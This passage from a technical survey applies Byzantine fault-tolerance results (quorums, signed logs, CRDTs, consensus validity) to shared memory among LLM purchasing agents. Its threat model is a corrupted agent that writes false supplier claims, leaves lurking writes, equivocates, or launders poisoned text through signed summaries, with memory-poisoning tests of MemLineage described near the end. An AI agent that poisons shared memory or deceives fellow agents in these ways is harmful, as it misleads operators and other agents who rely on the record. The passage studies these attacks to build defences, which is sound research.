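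Adding servers does not always help. If the operator had only four data centres, and an attacker could take over any one of them completely, the four sets of servers that might be corrupted would together include every replica. No masking quorum system would then exist, even with a thousand servers in each centre. Signed entries would still work, because no three centres include every replica.

*MIRROR* (2026) applies similar reasoning to messages between language-model agents, where a sender uses several routes and the recipient relies on a majority of them. Five routes through one provider give no protection if that provider is compromised, but five routes split two, two and one between three providers can tolerate the compromise of any one provider. The paper warns that two providers may secretly resell the same infrastructure, in which case more routes could be compromised together than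 the operator thinks. The same could happen with data centres.

The proofs do not assume that servers fail independently, and need only a correct b or a correct list. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) agrees, stating that the guarantees rest on explicit bounds and overlaps. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) states that the theory does assume independence, and therefore calls it unsafe for language models that share errors. Independence matters earlier, when the operator has to justify choosing b = 1 rather than b = 4. In *Small Byzantine Quorum Systems*, Martin and colleagues note that making break-ins independent may require several separate implementations of the server and its operating system. These are expensive, which is a reason to want protocols that need few replicas.

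*Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!* (2026) criticises the fixed threshold on similar grounds, because servers differ in how often they fail and many can fail at once after a software update. It argues for reasoning directly about the probability of faults. A fail-prone system can account for shared causes of failure but not for probabilities, since each set of servers is either on its list or not. Fail-prone systems remain in use, however. *Monotone Erasure Codes* (2026) extends a method for spreading pieces of stored data across servers from simple thresholds to general fail-prone systems.

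### Load

Larger quorums also mean more work for each server. Malkhi and Reiter measure this by the load, which is the probability that the busiest server takes part in a given read or write. This is a best case, because it assumes that no server has failed and that agents choose quorums in the way that spreads the work most evenly.

In the threshold construction used so far, any q of the r servers form a quorum, so the load is q/r. For unsigned entries, q is at least (r + 2b + 1)/2, so every server handles more than half of all operations, no matter how many servers the operator adds.

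The grid construction can do better. It arranges the replicas in a square with √r rows and √r columns, and a quorum consists of one full column and 2b + 1 full rows. The column of one quorum crosses all 2b + 1 rows of the other, which gives the overlap that unsigned entries need. Since b corrupted replicas can make b rows unusable, the square must have at least 3b + 1 rows. Malkhi, Reiter and Wool, in *The Load and Availability of Byzantine Quorum Systems*, prove that no masking quorum system can have a load below √((2b + 1)/r). The formulas give these loads:

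| Replicas | b | Threshold | Grid | Lower bound for any construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 63% | 81% | 43% |
| 49 | 1 | 53% | 51% | 25% |
| 1,024 | 1 | 50% | 12% | 5% |
| 1,024 | 10 | 51% | 67% | 14% |

With b = 1, the grid needs smaller quorums than the threshold system only once there are at least 49 replicas. With 1,024 replicas, the grid's quorums are much smaller for b = 1 but larger for b = 10, because each quorum must then include 21 full rows. A grid would not help a company with seven purchasing agents, but it might help a memory that serves many thousands of agents.

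A grid also stops working when every row contains a crashed server, because no full row is left. Malkhi and colleagues compare designs with 1,024 servers, a load of about one quarter and a 1-in-8 chance that any given server has crashed. An improved grid that tolerates 15 corrupted servers would be unavailable at least 64% of the time. A nested design, which divides the servers into groups of four and requires three out of four at each of five levels, also tolerates 15 but would be unavailable at most 0.01% of the time. No design can combine a very low load with very high resilience, because the number of crashes a system is certain to survive cannot exceed the number of servers multiplied by the load.

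### Faster quorums for distant servers

When replicas are on different continents, how long a write takes depends on the slowest replica in the fastest available quorum. Recent work tries to shorten writes by giving some replicas more weight than others. Gnan, Kapitza and Berger (2026), in *Exploring Adaptive Byzantine Quorum Systems to Improve Latency in the WAN*, compared several quorum constructions in one system that uses dissemination quorums to put requests in a common order. They simulated 16 replicas in 16 regions of Amazon's cloud, using recorded network delays.

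Sixteen replicas could tolerate five corrupted ones (b = 5). In their first comparison, the researchers set b = 2, which requires only seven replicas and so leaves nine extra. In the weighted construction, the four best-connected replicas have 5.5 votes each, the other twelve have one each, and a quorum needs 23 of the 34 votes. The smallest quorum is therefore the four best-connected replicas plus any other one, five in total, whereas the threshold construction needs ten. Safety still holds because any two quorums share at least 23 + 23 − 34 = 12 votes, and two corrupted replicas have at most 11. In the committee construction, only seven well-connected replicas vote, and any five of them form a quorum.

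Clients in Europe, near the favoured replicas, waited an average of 365 milliseconds per request with the threshold construction, 191 with weights and 187 with a committee. Clients elsewhere saw smaller improvements. The grid was the slowest of the four constructions. Most of the advantage of weights and committees comes from accepting a lower b. At b = 4, the averages across all regions were 453 milliseconds for weights and 443 for a committee, compared with 486 for the threshold.

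The faster constructions can also slow some reads. With b = 3, when clients had to collect a full quorum of answers themselves, those in Oceania waited 243 milliseconds instead of 201 because the favoured replicas were far away. This matters for a shared memory because agents may read a file much more often than they write to it.

An adaptive system reassigns the votes as network delays change, but it relies on the replicas to report those delays, and a corrupted replica can report false ones. In *Robust and Automated Reconfiguration of Byzantine Wide-Area Replication*, Chotkan, Nasrulin and colleagues (2026) found that false reports increased the delay by about 9.5% in an existing system, Aware, and by about 3% with their own method, which filters out inconsistent reports. In one example with five replicas, allowing more varied weights reduced the delay from about 152 to 125 milliseconds.

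Chotkan and colleagues give a test for whether a set of weights is safe. Let W be the total number of votes and H the number held by the b heaviest replicas. A quorum must require more than (W + H)/2 votes, so that any two quorums share an uncorrupted replica, and at most W − H, so that the b heaviest replicas cannot block the system. If the weights pass this test, a replica that misreports its delays can slow the system down but can't make it return a wrong entry.

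### A lying writer on honest servers

All these thresholds depend on the number of corrupted replicas. If the agents trust the operator of the supplier file and all its machines, then b = 0, and both 3b + 1 and 4b + 1 equal one server. More replicas would still help protect the file against crashes, lost disks, and an attacker who can break into only some of the machines. They would not help against a dishonest operator, who controls every replica. To guard against a dishonest operator, the agents would need replicas run by separate organisations.

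None of this stops agent 3 from writing that the unsafe supplier is certified. Malkhi and Reiter's basic protocol assumes well-behaved clients. They also extend it to writers that send different values to different replicas, but agent 3 asks for the current timestamps, chooses a higher one and sends the same false sentence to every replica. When agent 5 later reads the file from five uncorrupted replicas, it receives at least four identical answers with the same valid timestamp, all copies of agent 3's statement.

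## Corrupted writers and the limits of storage protocols

Agent 3 followed the storage protocol when it wrote its false sentence, but a corrupted writer can also break the protocol. *Byzantine Clients Rendered Harmless*, by Liskov and Rodrigues, shows what such a writer can do to the other users of a replicated store and how much of it the replicas can prevent.

### Four ways to abuse a quorum protocol

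A corrupted client can abuse Malkhi and Reiter's protocol for signed entries in four ways:

- It can send different values with the same timestamp to different replicas, so that two readers get different answers and neither answer is newer.
- It can carry out only part of a write, for instance at one replica, so that what a reader sees depends on which replicas respond.
- It can choose an enormous timestamp and use up the range of numbers, which leaves no higher timestamp for anyone else.
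- It can sign many writes in advance and give them to an accomplice, who sends them after the operator has removed the client.

Liskov and Rodrigues call a write that arrives after its author has been removed a lurking write. Suppose the operator discovers on Tuesday that agent 3 is corrupted, shuts it down and corrects the supplier's record. On Wednesday an accomplice sends an update that agent 3 signed last week, and the record again lists the supplier as certified.

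### The three-phase write

Liskov and Rodrigues use 3b + 1 replicas and quorums of 2b + 1, no more than Malkhi and Reiter need for signed entries. The difference is that a client must justify each step with a proof, which is a set of signed certificates from 2b + 1 replicas that all confirm the same fact. A write has three phases:

1. **Read.** The client asks for the current timestamp. Each replica returns its timestamp with a proof that a quorum approved it.
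2. **Prepare.** The client proposes the next timestamp and a hash of its value, a short fingerprint that changes if the value changes. It attaches the proof from phase 1 and a proof that its own previous write finished. Each replica that approves returns a certificate, and 2b + 1 of these form a prepare proof.
3. **Write.** The client sends the value with the prepare proof. The replicas check the value against the hash, store it if its timestamp is higher than theirs, and return certificates that together prove the write has finished.

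In phase 2, a replica rejects any timestamp that isn't exactly one step above a proven one, so no client can use up the range of timestamps. It also rejects a second value for a timestamp it has already approved, and any request from a client that still has another write pending. Partial writes do little harm, because a reader that finds a newer value at only one replica can check the prepare proof and copy the value to the others before returning it.

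The limit of one pending write restricts what agent 3 can leave behind. Suppose there are four replicas, A to D, and C is corrupted. Agent 3 prepares the entry "certified" with timestamp 9, gets certificates from A, B and C, and deliberately stops there. It then tries to prepare a second false entry with timestamp 10. C will sign anything, and D may sign because it did not receive the first request, but A and B refuse until agent 3 proves that it finished the first write. Without that proof, agent 3 can get at most two of the three certificates it needs.

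For the general argument, let T be the (b + 1)th highest timestamp that uncorrupted replicas hold when the client is removed. At most b uncorrupted replicas hold anything higher, so even with the b corrupted ones, at most 2b replicas can have certified that a write above T finished, one fewer than a proof requires. If the client had prepared two writes above T, some uncorrupted replica would have approved both, and it would have approved the second only after seeing proof that the first had finished. No such proof can exist, so the client can have at most one prepared write above T. Readers will never see its prepared writes at or below T, because every quorum includes an uncorrupted replica that already holds T or something newer.

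A faster version usually needs only two phases, but allows two lurking writes. Another variant guarantees that a lurking write is no longer visible once uncorrupted clients have written twice after the removal. These limits apply to a single stored object, and the replicas keep a separate list of pending writes for each object. If the operator stores every supplier's record as its own object, agent 3 could leave a lurking write on each record it is allowed to edit.

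The limits also depend on who holds the secret key. If agent 3 has given its key to an accomplice, the accomplice can still sign new writes after agent 3 is removed. Liskov and Rodrigues suggest keeping keys in secure hardware that signs messages without revealing the key. Cohen and Keidar add in *Tame the Wild with Byzantine Linearizability* (2021) that the approach relies on someone eventually detecting and removing corrupted clients. That assumption is reasonable for a company that runs its own agents, but less so for a cryptocurrency, where attackers never leave.

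None of this affects what a client may write while it still has access. Liskov and Rodrigues acknowledge, as Castro and Liskov did, that a dishonest client can still write garbage. The replicas receive only a hash of the value during the prepare phase, so they approve agent 3's sentence without checking its content. Their protocol keeps the variable usable for the other clients and makes it recoverable after the dishonest client is gone.

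### A register that anyone can overwrite

A register is a stored variable that processes can read and write. Mostéfaoui, Petrolia and colleagues (2015) argue in *Mémoire partagée fiable dans les systèmes asynchones avec processus Byzantins* that a register with several writers can't offer any non-trivial guarantee once one of them is Byzantine, because that writer can corrupt any register it may write to.

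Suppose the supplier file has a single field for the unsafe supplier's status. Agent 2 writes "not certified". Agent 3 checks the field every second and changes it back to "certified". Agent 5 may never see agent 2's entry, even though the write succeeded and every replica works correctly. A single corrupted writer like agent 3 can cause this no matter how many honest writers there are.

Liskov and Rodrigues's register allows several writers, some of them corrupted. Their result and this one are both right because they concern different guarantees. Liskov and Rodrigues guarantee that a read returns the latest write, and agent 5 does receive the latest write, which is agent 3's. Cohen and Keidar observe that multi-writer registers meet the formal condition for correctness without any changes but are useless in practice, because an adversary that controls the timing can prevent all communication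 between uncorrupted processes.

Signatures help only partly. If the field belonged to agent 2, readers could ignore any entry without agent 2's signature. But if agent 3 could still write to the field, it could replace the current entry with an older one that agent 2 had signed, perhaps one from before a failed inspection.

*Byzantine-linearizable Single-Writer Multi-Reader Register in the GPU-Inspired Shared Memory Model* (Georgiou, Peri and colleagues, 2026) deals with this problem on graphics processors, where threads share memory without access control. One of its designs keeps a window of recent signed writes instead of only the latest, and works even if all but one of the threads are corrupted. This design relies on a hardware scheduler that gives every thread a turn and limits what a thread can do in each turn. An ordinary database has no such scheduler, so agent 3 could write a thousand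 times between two of agent 2's entries unless the operator limited its rate.

### One register for each writer

The simpler remedy is to stop agents from writing to the same place. Mostéfaoui and colleagues give each of the n processes its own register, which every process can read but only its owner can write to. Agent 3 can fill its own register with falsehoods, but it cannot overwrite agent 2's warning.

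Mostéfaoui and colleagues have every process keep a copy of all the registers, instead of using separate servers. A corrupted writer is therefore also a corrupted replica, and f and b are the same number. Their algorithm requires n > 3f, by the same overlap argument that gave r ≥ 3b + 1 for servers, so a system of seven agents can tolerate two corrupted ones.

The algorithm uses no signatures, so agents compare what they receive to prevent a corrupted writer from getting different versions of an entry accepted. A writer sends its entry to every agent, and each agent repeats ("echoes") the first version it receives to all the others. A version can proceed only if more than (n + f)/2 agents echo it, here five of the seven. If agents 3 and 4 are corrupted, agent 3 might send "certified" to some agents and "not certified" to others. The two corrupted agents can echo both versions, which makes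 four echoes, and the five uncorrupted agents echo one version each, so there are at most nine. The two versions would need ten between them, so at most one can proceed. Further messages ensure that if one uncorrupted agent accepts the entry, all of them eventually do.

To read, an agent asks the others how recent their copies are and waits until its own is at least as recent as those of n − f agents. Before returning the entry, it waits until n − f agents confirm that they have caught up, so that no later reader can get an older one. A read takes 4n messages, or 28 for seven agents, while the number of messages for a write grows with n².

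All of this restricts a corrupted owner to writing one sequence of entries, which everyone sees in the same order. Mostéfaoui and colleagues note that the entries can still contain fake values.

### What more than half the agents can achieve

If a trusted database stores the registers, the agents can tolerate more corruption among themselves. Cohen and Keidar studied this case, assuming that the registers are reliable, that each has one writer, and that the agents can sign their entries.

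Cohen and Keidar first had to define what it means for an object to work correctly when some of its users don't follow the rules. The usual standard is linearizability, which requires every operation to appear to take effect at a single instant between its start and its end, in an order that obeys the object's rules. A corrupted agent may not perform recognisable operations, so Cohen and Keidar consider only the record of what the uncorrupted agents did and saw. An execution is *Byzantine linearizable* if adding some imaginary operations by the corrupted agents to that record would make it linearizable.

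A single register meets this condition easily. If agent 5 reads "certified" in agent 3's register, one can simply add a write of "certified" by agent 3 just before the read. If agent 6 then reads "not certified", one adds another write. Stronger objects rule out more:

- A reliable broadcast object accepts one value for each numbered message, so two uncorrupted agents can't receive different versions of agent 3's message 12.
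- A snapshot object returns the contents of all the registers as they stood at one instant. Agent 5 could use it to compare a price, a delivery time and an inspection result from three different agents without their changing halfway through.

Cohen and Keidar show that agents can build both objects from single-writer registers if fewer than half the agents are corrupted (f < n/2). They also prove that this is impossible when f ≥ n/2 and f > 2. Seven agents can therefore tolerate three corrupted ones instead of two.

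The impossibility proof uses payments, which agents could process if they had either object. Suppose three of six agents are corrupted, and one of the corrupted agents owns a single coin. Any three agents must be able to complete a payment on their own, because the other three may have crashed. The corrupted three pay someone, restore their registers to the earlier contents, and take part in a second payment of the same coin. The registers now fit two different histories, so the remaining agents can't tell which payment was genuine.

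Aguilera, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) explain why shared registers reduce the number of agents required from 3f + 1 to 2f + 1. When agents only exchange messages, a slow network can keep two uncorrupted agents from receiving each other's messages while corrupted agents send each of them a different one. With reliable registers, each agent can record the message it received and then read everyone else's record. Whichever of two uncorrupted agents reads later must see what the other wrote, so at least one of them notices the conflict.

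Aguilera and colleagues prove that reliable broadcast with the smaller number of agents, n = 2f + 1, can require signatures from at least n − f − 2 uncorrupted agents, which is two of the seven when f = 3. They are concerned about the delay, since signing a message took up to 28 times as long as sending it over a fast data-centre network. This delay hardly matters for language-model agents, because model calls are so slow. *MemLineage* reports an overhead of less than a millisecond per memory operation, far less than the time a model call takes.

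The uncorrupted agents must also keep taking part. Cohen and Keidar prove that with n = 2f + 1, the guarantee fails if even one uncorrupted agent stops. This could be difficult for agents that run only when they have a task. If three of the seven purchasing agents are corrupted, the other four must all keep checking the registers, even on days when they have nothing to buy.

### Lying without being able to deny it

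The owner of a single-writer register can still change or delete an entry after others have read it. Agent 3 could write that the supplier is certified, wait until agent 5 has read this and placed an order, and then delete the entry. Agent 5 would then have no way to show the other agents what it read.

The remedy in *You can lie but not deny* (Hu and Toueg, 2025) is three registers that provide the useful properties of signatures without using signatures. With a *verifiable* register, the owner can sign a value it wrote earlier, and any reader can check whether the owner signed it. An *authenticated* register signs each value automatically as the owner writes it. With either register, once an uncorrupted reader has confirmed that agent 3 signed a value, every later check of that value by an uncorrupted reader also confirms it, even if agent 3 has since overwritten the value.

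A *sticky* register goes further and never changes after its first value is written. This prevents agent 3 from writing a validly signed "certified" and then a validly signed "not certified", which signatures alone would allow. A sticky register can also limit each agent to a single bid or vote.

Hu and Toueg's method builds these registers from ordinary single-writer ones when n > 3f, and they prove that no method without signatures can tolerate more corrupted agents once there are at least three agents. If agents use this method to remove the signatures from Cohen and Keidar's objects, the seven agents can again tolerate only two corrupted agents, not three.

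### Convergence with any number of corrupted writers

Some guarantees don't require a limit on f. Conflict-free replicated data types, or CRDTs, are data structures in which simultaneous updates give the same result when applied in any order. A simple example is a set to which agents can only add items. Each agent updates its own copy without waiting for the others and exchanges updates with them later. Any two agents that have received the same updates have identical copies.

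Most CRDTs assume that every agent follows the protocol. *Making CRDTs Byzantine Fault Tolerant* (Kleppmann, 2022) shows how they fail when one doesn't. Agents often number their updates and compare only the highest number they have received from each agent. A corrupted agent 3 could send "certified" to agent 5 and "not certified" to agent 6, both as its update number 1. Agents 5 and 6 would then compare numbers, conclude that they have the same updates and never exchange the two entries.

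Kleppmann identifies each update by its hash instead of a number. An update also contains the hashes of the latest updates its author had seen, so the updates form a graph that leads back to the beginning. Two agents compare the hashes at the ends of their graphs, which match only if everything before them matches too. If the hashes differ, the agents work out which updates each is missing and send them. Agents 5 and 6 now both end up with "certified" and "not certified" as two separate entries by agent 3.

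Reliable broadcast allows only one message per number, so it needs a quorum to choose that message. A CRDT can keep both versions of update number 1, so the agents don't have to vote on which is real. This is why Kleppmann's method works with any number of corrupted agents, even if only two honest ones remain.

*On Conflict-Free Replicated Data Types and Equivocation in Byzantine Setups* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion for CRDTs whose valid updates can never conflict. An attacker can't make these replicas diverge by sending them different updates, so it can only withhold updates. To defeat withholding, the uncorrupted agents must be able to communicate directly or through other uncorrupted agents. If agents 5 and 6 could communicate only through agent 3, no protocol could ensure that their files match.

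Agents must also make the same decision about which updates are valid. Kleppmann has them judge each update only by the earlier updates it refers to, which are the same for every agent. He expects this rule and the hashes to be enough to protect most CRDTs that work by exchanging operations, but leaves the proof for particular algorithms to later work.

The number of servers matters again if agents don't keep their own copies. *Byzantine-tolerant Distributed Grow-only Sets* (2021) develops an add-only set that needs no consensus protocol, for systems with servers and clients. According to *Process-Commutative Distributed Objects* (2023), any client may be corrupted in this design, but fewer than a third of the servers can be.

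### Which rules survive without a limit

Agents can converge on a combined file that breaks the company's rules. *Byzantine Eventual Consistency and the Fundamental Limits of Peer-to-Peer Databases* (Kleppmann and Howard, 2020) proves exactly which rules agents can maintain when any number of them may be corrupted. Such a rule must be *invariant-confluent*, meaning that if two agents each make a change that respects the rule, the two changes together also respect it.

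Adding a signed statement to a set meets this condition. A rule that each supplier has exactly one status does not meet it, because two agents can enter different statuses in the same empty field. A spending limit also fails to meet it. Suppose the purchasing budget has €10,000 left, agents 1 and 2 are honest, and the other five are corrupted. Agents 1 and 2 each try to place an order for €8,000, and messages between them are slow. Each must be able to proceed without hearing from the other, because the other might have crashed. The corrupted agents don't tell either honest agent about the other's order. Both orders go through, and the company spends €16,000.

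Kleppmann and Howard's proof has the same structure, and it covers every protocol that keeps working when one replica is unreachable. They suggest using a consensus protocol only for the parts of an application that need one. An auction can collect bids no matter how many participants are corrupted, and needs consensus only to choose the winner. The supplier file can collect reports in the same way and use consensus only for decisions such as approving a supplier or spending the last of the budget.

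The various bounds differ because the models store the data in different places and promise different things:

| Source | Where the data is | What uncorrupted agents get | Main assumptions | Corrupted agents tolerated out of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liskov and Rodrigues | 3b + 1 separate servers | Reads of the latest write, and at most one lurking write per removed client and object | Signatures; at most b corrupted servers | Any number |
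| Mostéfaoui and colleagues | Copies held by the agents | One consistent register per writer | No signatures; n > 3f | 2 |
| Cohen and Keidar | Reliable single-writer registers | Reliable broadcast and snapshots | Signatures; n > 2f; uncorrupted agents keep taking part | 3 |
| Hu and Toueg | Reliable single-writer registers | Values that the writer can't deny | No signatures; n > 3f | 2 |
| Kleppmann | Each agent's own copy | Copies that eventually match | Uncorrupted agents can reach one another; updates commute | Any number |

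### Signed logs for the seven agents

For the supplier file, these results support replacing shared fields with one append-only log per agent. An agent can add entries to its own log but can't change or remove them. Each entry contains the text, a running number, the hash of the agent's previous entry and the agent's signature. To correct a mistake, the agent adds a new entry that refers to the old one.

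Agent 3 then can't overwrite agent 2's warning, and it can't quietly withdraw its own claim after agent 5 has acted on it. If it signs two different entries with the same number, anyone who sees both can prove misconduct. A corrupted server can still hide the newest entries, but agents that compare their latest hashes will notice that their logs differ. If the operator's storage is reliable, these protections hold for any number of corrupted writers.

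MemLineage keeps such a log and arranges the hashes of all entries in a tree, so that a short proof can show that a given entry is in the log. To delete an entry, the host adds a marker with the reason, and the record of the original entry stays. An early version had a flaw in how it handled the list of keys. Registering an existing writer again would have silently replaced its key, which could have made old entries appear to come from an attacker.

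In tests without its other defences, MemLineage's signatures and log stopped one of three scripted attacks, in which the attacker's entries came from an unregistered writer. They failed against the other two, in which a registered agent signed the poisoned content, whether it received the text ready-made or composed it from planted material. Because the tests used a scripted agent instead of a live model, they show which attacks can pass the signature check but not how often those attacks would succeed in practice.

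A signature can even make a claim look more reliable than it is. Suppose agent 3 is honest but summarises the unsafe supplier's email in its own words and signs the summary. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, calls this laundering, because the rewritten note no longer shows where the information came from. Louck proposes that a trusted monitor record the original channel, such as an outside email, when the agent writes the entry, and pass this label on to everything derived from it. The design excludes memory shared between agents, but the seven logs could include the same field if the operator's software, rather than the agent, filled it in.

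In Kleppmann's scheme, a corrupted agent can create updates that appear to be very old, and an accomplice could release them after the agent is removed. The notice that removes agent 3 should therefore specify the last entry in that agent's log that remains valid. This is simple with one trusted database, but with separate copies, some agents may already have acted on an entry that the notice excludes.

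Agents also should not be free to cancel one another's statements. *StateFuse* (Volkov, Li and Luo, 2026) presents a memory for agents that keeps every claim and lets a later entry retract it. One type of retraction applies to every copy of a claim, including copies that arrive afterwards. This is useful when a correction reaches a replica before the error does, and StateFuse guarantees matching results only between well-behaved replicas. In the supplier file, though, agent 3 could retract "failed inspection" before agent 2 had reported it. Letting each agent retract only its own entries would prevent this.

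Readers can also miss a dispute even when the log is complete. Volkov and colleagues tested several ways of presenting stored claims on 282 questions with conflicting information. Systems that grouped competing claims showed the conflict every time, while a plain log and a memory that kept only the latest value never did. All the systems answered 97.5% of the questions correctly, because the latest claim was usually right. When the researchers made the conflict-preserving systems decline to answer doubtful cases, accuracy fell to 64.9%, but this prevented hardly any errors, and confident wrong answers still made up 2.1% of the total.

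The results differed in a simulated task where agents could check a claim before acting. Agents that saw the competing claims always succeeded after checking. Agents that saw only one value succeeded 60% of the time and acted confidently on a wrong value in the other 40%. Showing a conflict is therefore most useful when the reader has a way to resolve it. With signed logs, agent 5 would see "certified" from agent 3 next to "not certified" from agent 2, both validly signed, and would still have to find out which is true.

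## How many writers must confirm a claim

Agent 5 could settle the conflict between agents 2 and 3 by inspecting the certificate. If it can't, it can ask how many other agents have inspected it and what they found.

### Two confirmations, three observers

If at most f writers are corrupted, then at least one of any f + 1 writers who assert a claim is uncorrupted. A reader can therefore refuse any claim with fewer than f + 1 supporters, for the same reason that a reader of unsigned entries refuses a value returned by fewer than b + 1 replicas. The supporters must be separate agents that each checked the claim themselves. Agents repeating agent 3's entry don't count, and one attacker using several names counts only once. With f = 1, a claim in the supplier file needs two confirmations.

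If up to f agents may be corrupted, requiring f + 1 confirmations keeps false claims out, but it can also block true ones. Suppose k agents have observed a fact. Up to f of them may stay silent or contradict it, so a true claim is guaranteed only k − f confirmations. It is sure to pass if k − f ≥ f + 1, which means k ≥ 2f + 1.

With f = 1, three agents must observe each fact. Suppose agents 2, 3 and 4 all look up the unsafe supplier in the certifier's register. Agent 3 reports "certified", but agents 2 and 4 both report "not certified", which is enough to establish that answer. If only agents 2 and 3 had looked, each answer would have one report, and agent 5 could accept neither. If one report were enough, agent 3 could decide the answer alone.

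| Agents that observed the fact | Corrupted writers tolerated | Confirmations required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 or 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 or 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 |

Here f has to include every corrupted writer in the team, because a corrupted agent can claim to have checked the register when it hasn't. The operator can avoid this by appointing observers for each fact and ignoring everyone else's reports. Then f only has to include the corrupted agents among the observers, but the operator may unknowingly appoint several. If two of the seven agents are corrupted and the operator picks three observers at random, both corrupted agents are picked in 5 of the 35 possible selections (14%).

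The first row of the table, where a fact has only one observer, is a serious problem for shared memories because much of what an agent records is seen by no other agent, such as an email or a phone call with a supplier. No counting rule can establish such a fact if its only observer may be corrupted. The operator can send more agents to check, if the evidence still exists, or keep the entry as that agent's statement without treating it as established.

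### When an uncorrupted observer is wrong

The f + 1 rule guarantees that at least one uncorrupted writer supports the claim, but this ensures the claim is true only if uncorrupted writers are right. An honest agent that misreads the register therefore counts as a corrupted writer for that claim, and f must be large enough to cover such agents as well as attackers. If the company sets f = 1 because it expects at most one attacker, it leaves no room for a mistake by another agent.

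Suppose each honest observer has a 5% chance of reading "not certified" as "certified", independently of the others. With three observers, agent 3 needs only one of the other two to make this mistake, and the probability of that is 1 − 0.95², or about 10%. With five observers and three required confirmations, agent 3 needs two of the other four to err, and the probability falls to 1.4%. The extra observers help this much only if the errors are independent.

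Agent 5 can sometimes tell from the counts that the premise has failed. If "certified" and "not certified" both have f + 1 supporters, either more than f writers are corrupted or each answer has at least one uncorrupted observer behind it. So f was set too low, an uncorrupted observer is wrong, or the supplier's status changed between observations. In each case, agent 5 should stop relying on the count and have someone check.

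### What a joint decision must respect

Under the corroboration rule, each reader judges a claim for itself. Sometimes the agents must make a joint decision instead, such as whether to approve a supplier. Computer scientists call this the consensus problem. Each agent proposes a value, and the protocol must ensure that all uncorrupted agents eventually reach a decision (liveness) and that it is the same one (agreement).

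These two requirements are not enough. As Civit, Gilbert and colleagues (2023), in *On the Validity of Consensus (Extended Version)*, point out, agents could meet both by always choosing the same predetermined value, whatever anyone proposed. A third requirement, called validity, therefore connects the decision to the proposals. It comes in several versions:

| Requirement | What it guarantees |
|---|---|
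| Weak validity | If no agent is corrupted and all propose the same value, they decide that value |
| Strong validity | If all uncorrupted agents propose the same value, they decide that value |
| Strong consensus | The decision is always a value that some uncorrupted agent proposed |
| External validity | The decision passes a fixed test, such as a check of the certifier's signature |

The names vary between papers, and some authors use "strong validity" for the third requirement.

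Weak validity does not constrain the outcome once agent 3 is corrupted. Strong validity protects the other six agents only if they all propose the same value. *Exact Byzantine Consensus in Directed Graphs* (2012) describes a procedure in which the agents run a separate yes/no consensus on each bit of the value. This procedure satisfies strong validity, but when the uncorrupted agents disagree, it can produce a value that none of them proposed.

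Suppose the file stores a supplier's status in two bits, with 00 for "never certified", 01 for "pending", 10 for "expired" and 11 for "certified". Three uncorrupted agents propose 01, the other three uncorrupted agents propose 10, and agent 3, which is corrupted, proposes 11. Each bit then has four votes for 1 and three for 0. If the majority decides each bit separately, the file records the supplier as certified, although none of the six uncorrupted agents proposed that status.

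External validity helps if a suitable test exists. But Goren, Moses and Spiegelman (2020) note in *Probabilistic Indistinguishability and the Quality of Validity in Byzantine Agreement* that the agents may decide on an attacker's value that passes the test even when all the honest agents proposed a different one.

### Why more possible answers mean less tolerance

Fitzi and Garay (2002), in *Efficient and Player-Optimal Strong Consensus*, describe strong consensus as agreement on a value "initially held by one of the good players". It would rule out the result in the two-bit example and, like the f + 1 rule, guarantees that at least one uncorrupted agent supports the value. But the number of agents it requires grows with the number of possible values, m. According to Xu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Fault-Tolerant Consensus With Voting Validity*, Neiger introduced the problem and showed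 that it has no solution if n ≤ m × f.

The proof divides the agents into equal groups, each proposing a different answer. For example, suppose there are six agents, f = 2 and three possible answers: "certified", "pending" and "not certified". Two agents propose each answer, and all six follow the protocol. Any one of the three pairs could be corrupted and behaving exactly as honest agents with that answer would. The messages are the same in all three cases, so the protocol makes the same decision. Whichever answer it chooses, there is a case in which only the corrupted pair proposed it.

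Signatures don't help, because the corrupted agents sign their own false proposals and never forge anything. More rounds of discussion don't help either. *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive* (2023) uses the same two-camp argument to show that strong validity requires n > 2f even with signatures. For yes/no questions, strong validity and strong consensus are equivalent, because if the uncorrupted agents disagree, each answer comes from at least one of them.

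The bound n > m × f assumes that messages arrive within a known time. If they can be delayed without limit, the agents must be able to decide without hearing from f of their colleagues, who may have crashed. The remaining n − f agents then have to satisfy the condition by themselves, so n − f > m × f, or n > (m + 1) × f. Constantinescu, Ghinea and colleagues (2024), in *Convex Consensus with Asynchronous Fallback*, attribute this second bound to Fitzi and Garay, and describe both bounds as sufficient as well as necessary. For seven agents, they give these limits:

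| Possible answers | Corrupted agents tolerated if messages arrive on time | Corrupted agents tolerated if delays are unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 (with signatures) | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 or 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 or more | 0 | 0 |

Even where strong consensus is possible, it guarantees little, because the agents may choose a value that one honest agent holds and all the other honest agents reject. People usually expect a vote to return the most common honest answer, which is harder to guarantee. In an example from Xu, Li and colleagues, seven honest agents out of ten vote 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3, so 0 should win. But the three corrupted agents all vote for 1, which wins by five votes to three. The researchers prove that no protocol can guarantee the right winner unless that answer leads the runner-up by more than f honest votes. For cases where a wrong result would be dangerous,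 they propose a protocol that may fail to reach a decision but never announces the wrong winner.

### Free text, numbers and undecided questions

An entry in a shared memory is usually a sentence, and the number of possible sentences is practically unlimited, so seven agents can easily write seven different ones. By the camp argument, a protocol that must choose one of them can't rule out choosing a corrupted agent's. Strong consensus on free text therefore can't tolerate even one corrupted agent.

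Choosing at random makes an attacker less likely to succeed, but success is still possible. Goren and colleagues studied randomised protocols on networks with unlimited delays. They prove that, with seven agents, no protocol designed to tolerate up to two corrupted ones can guarantee more than an 80% chance of deciding on a genuine proposal when one agent is corrupted, or 60% when two are. If at least five uncorrupted agents propose the same value, however, a protocol can guarantee a genuine decision.

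The simplest solution is to replace the sentence with a question that has few possible answers. "Is this supplier's certificate valid today?" has two, so seven agents could tolerate two or three corrupted ones. A form with fixed fields also prevents differences in wording from being counted as disagreement. If agent 2 writes "no valid certificate" and agent 4 writes "certification never granted", a program that compares the text will count them as disagreeing, even though both mean that the certificate isn't valid.

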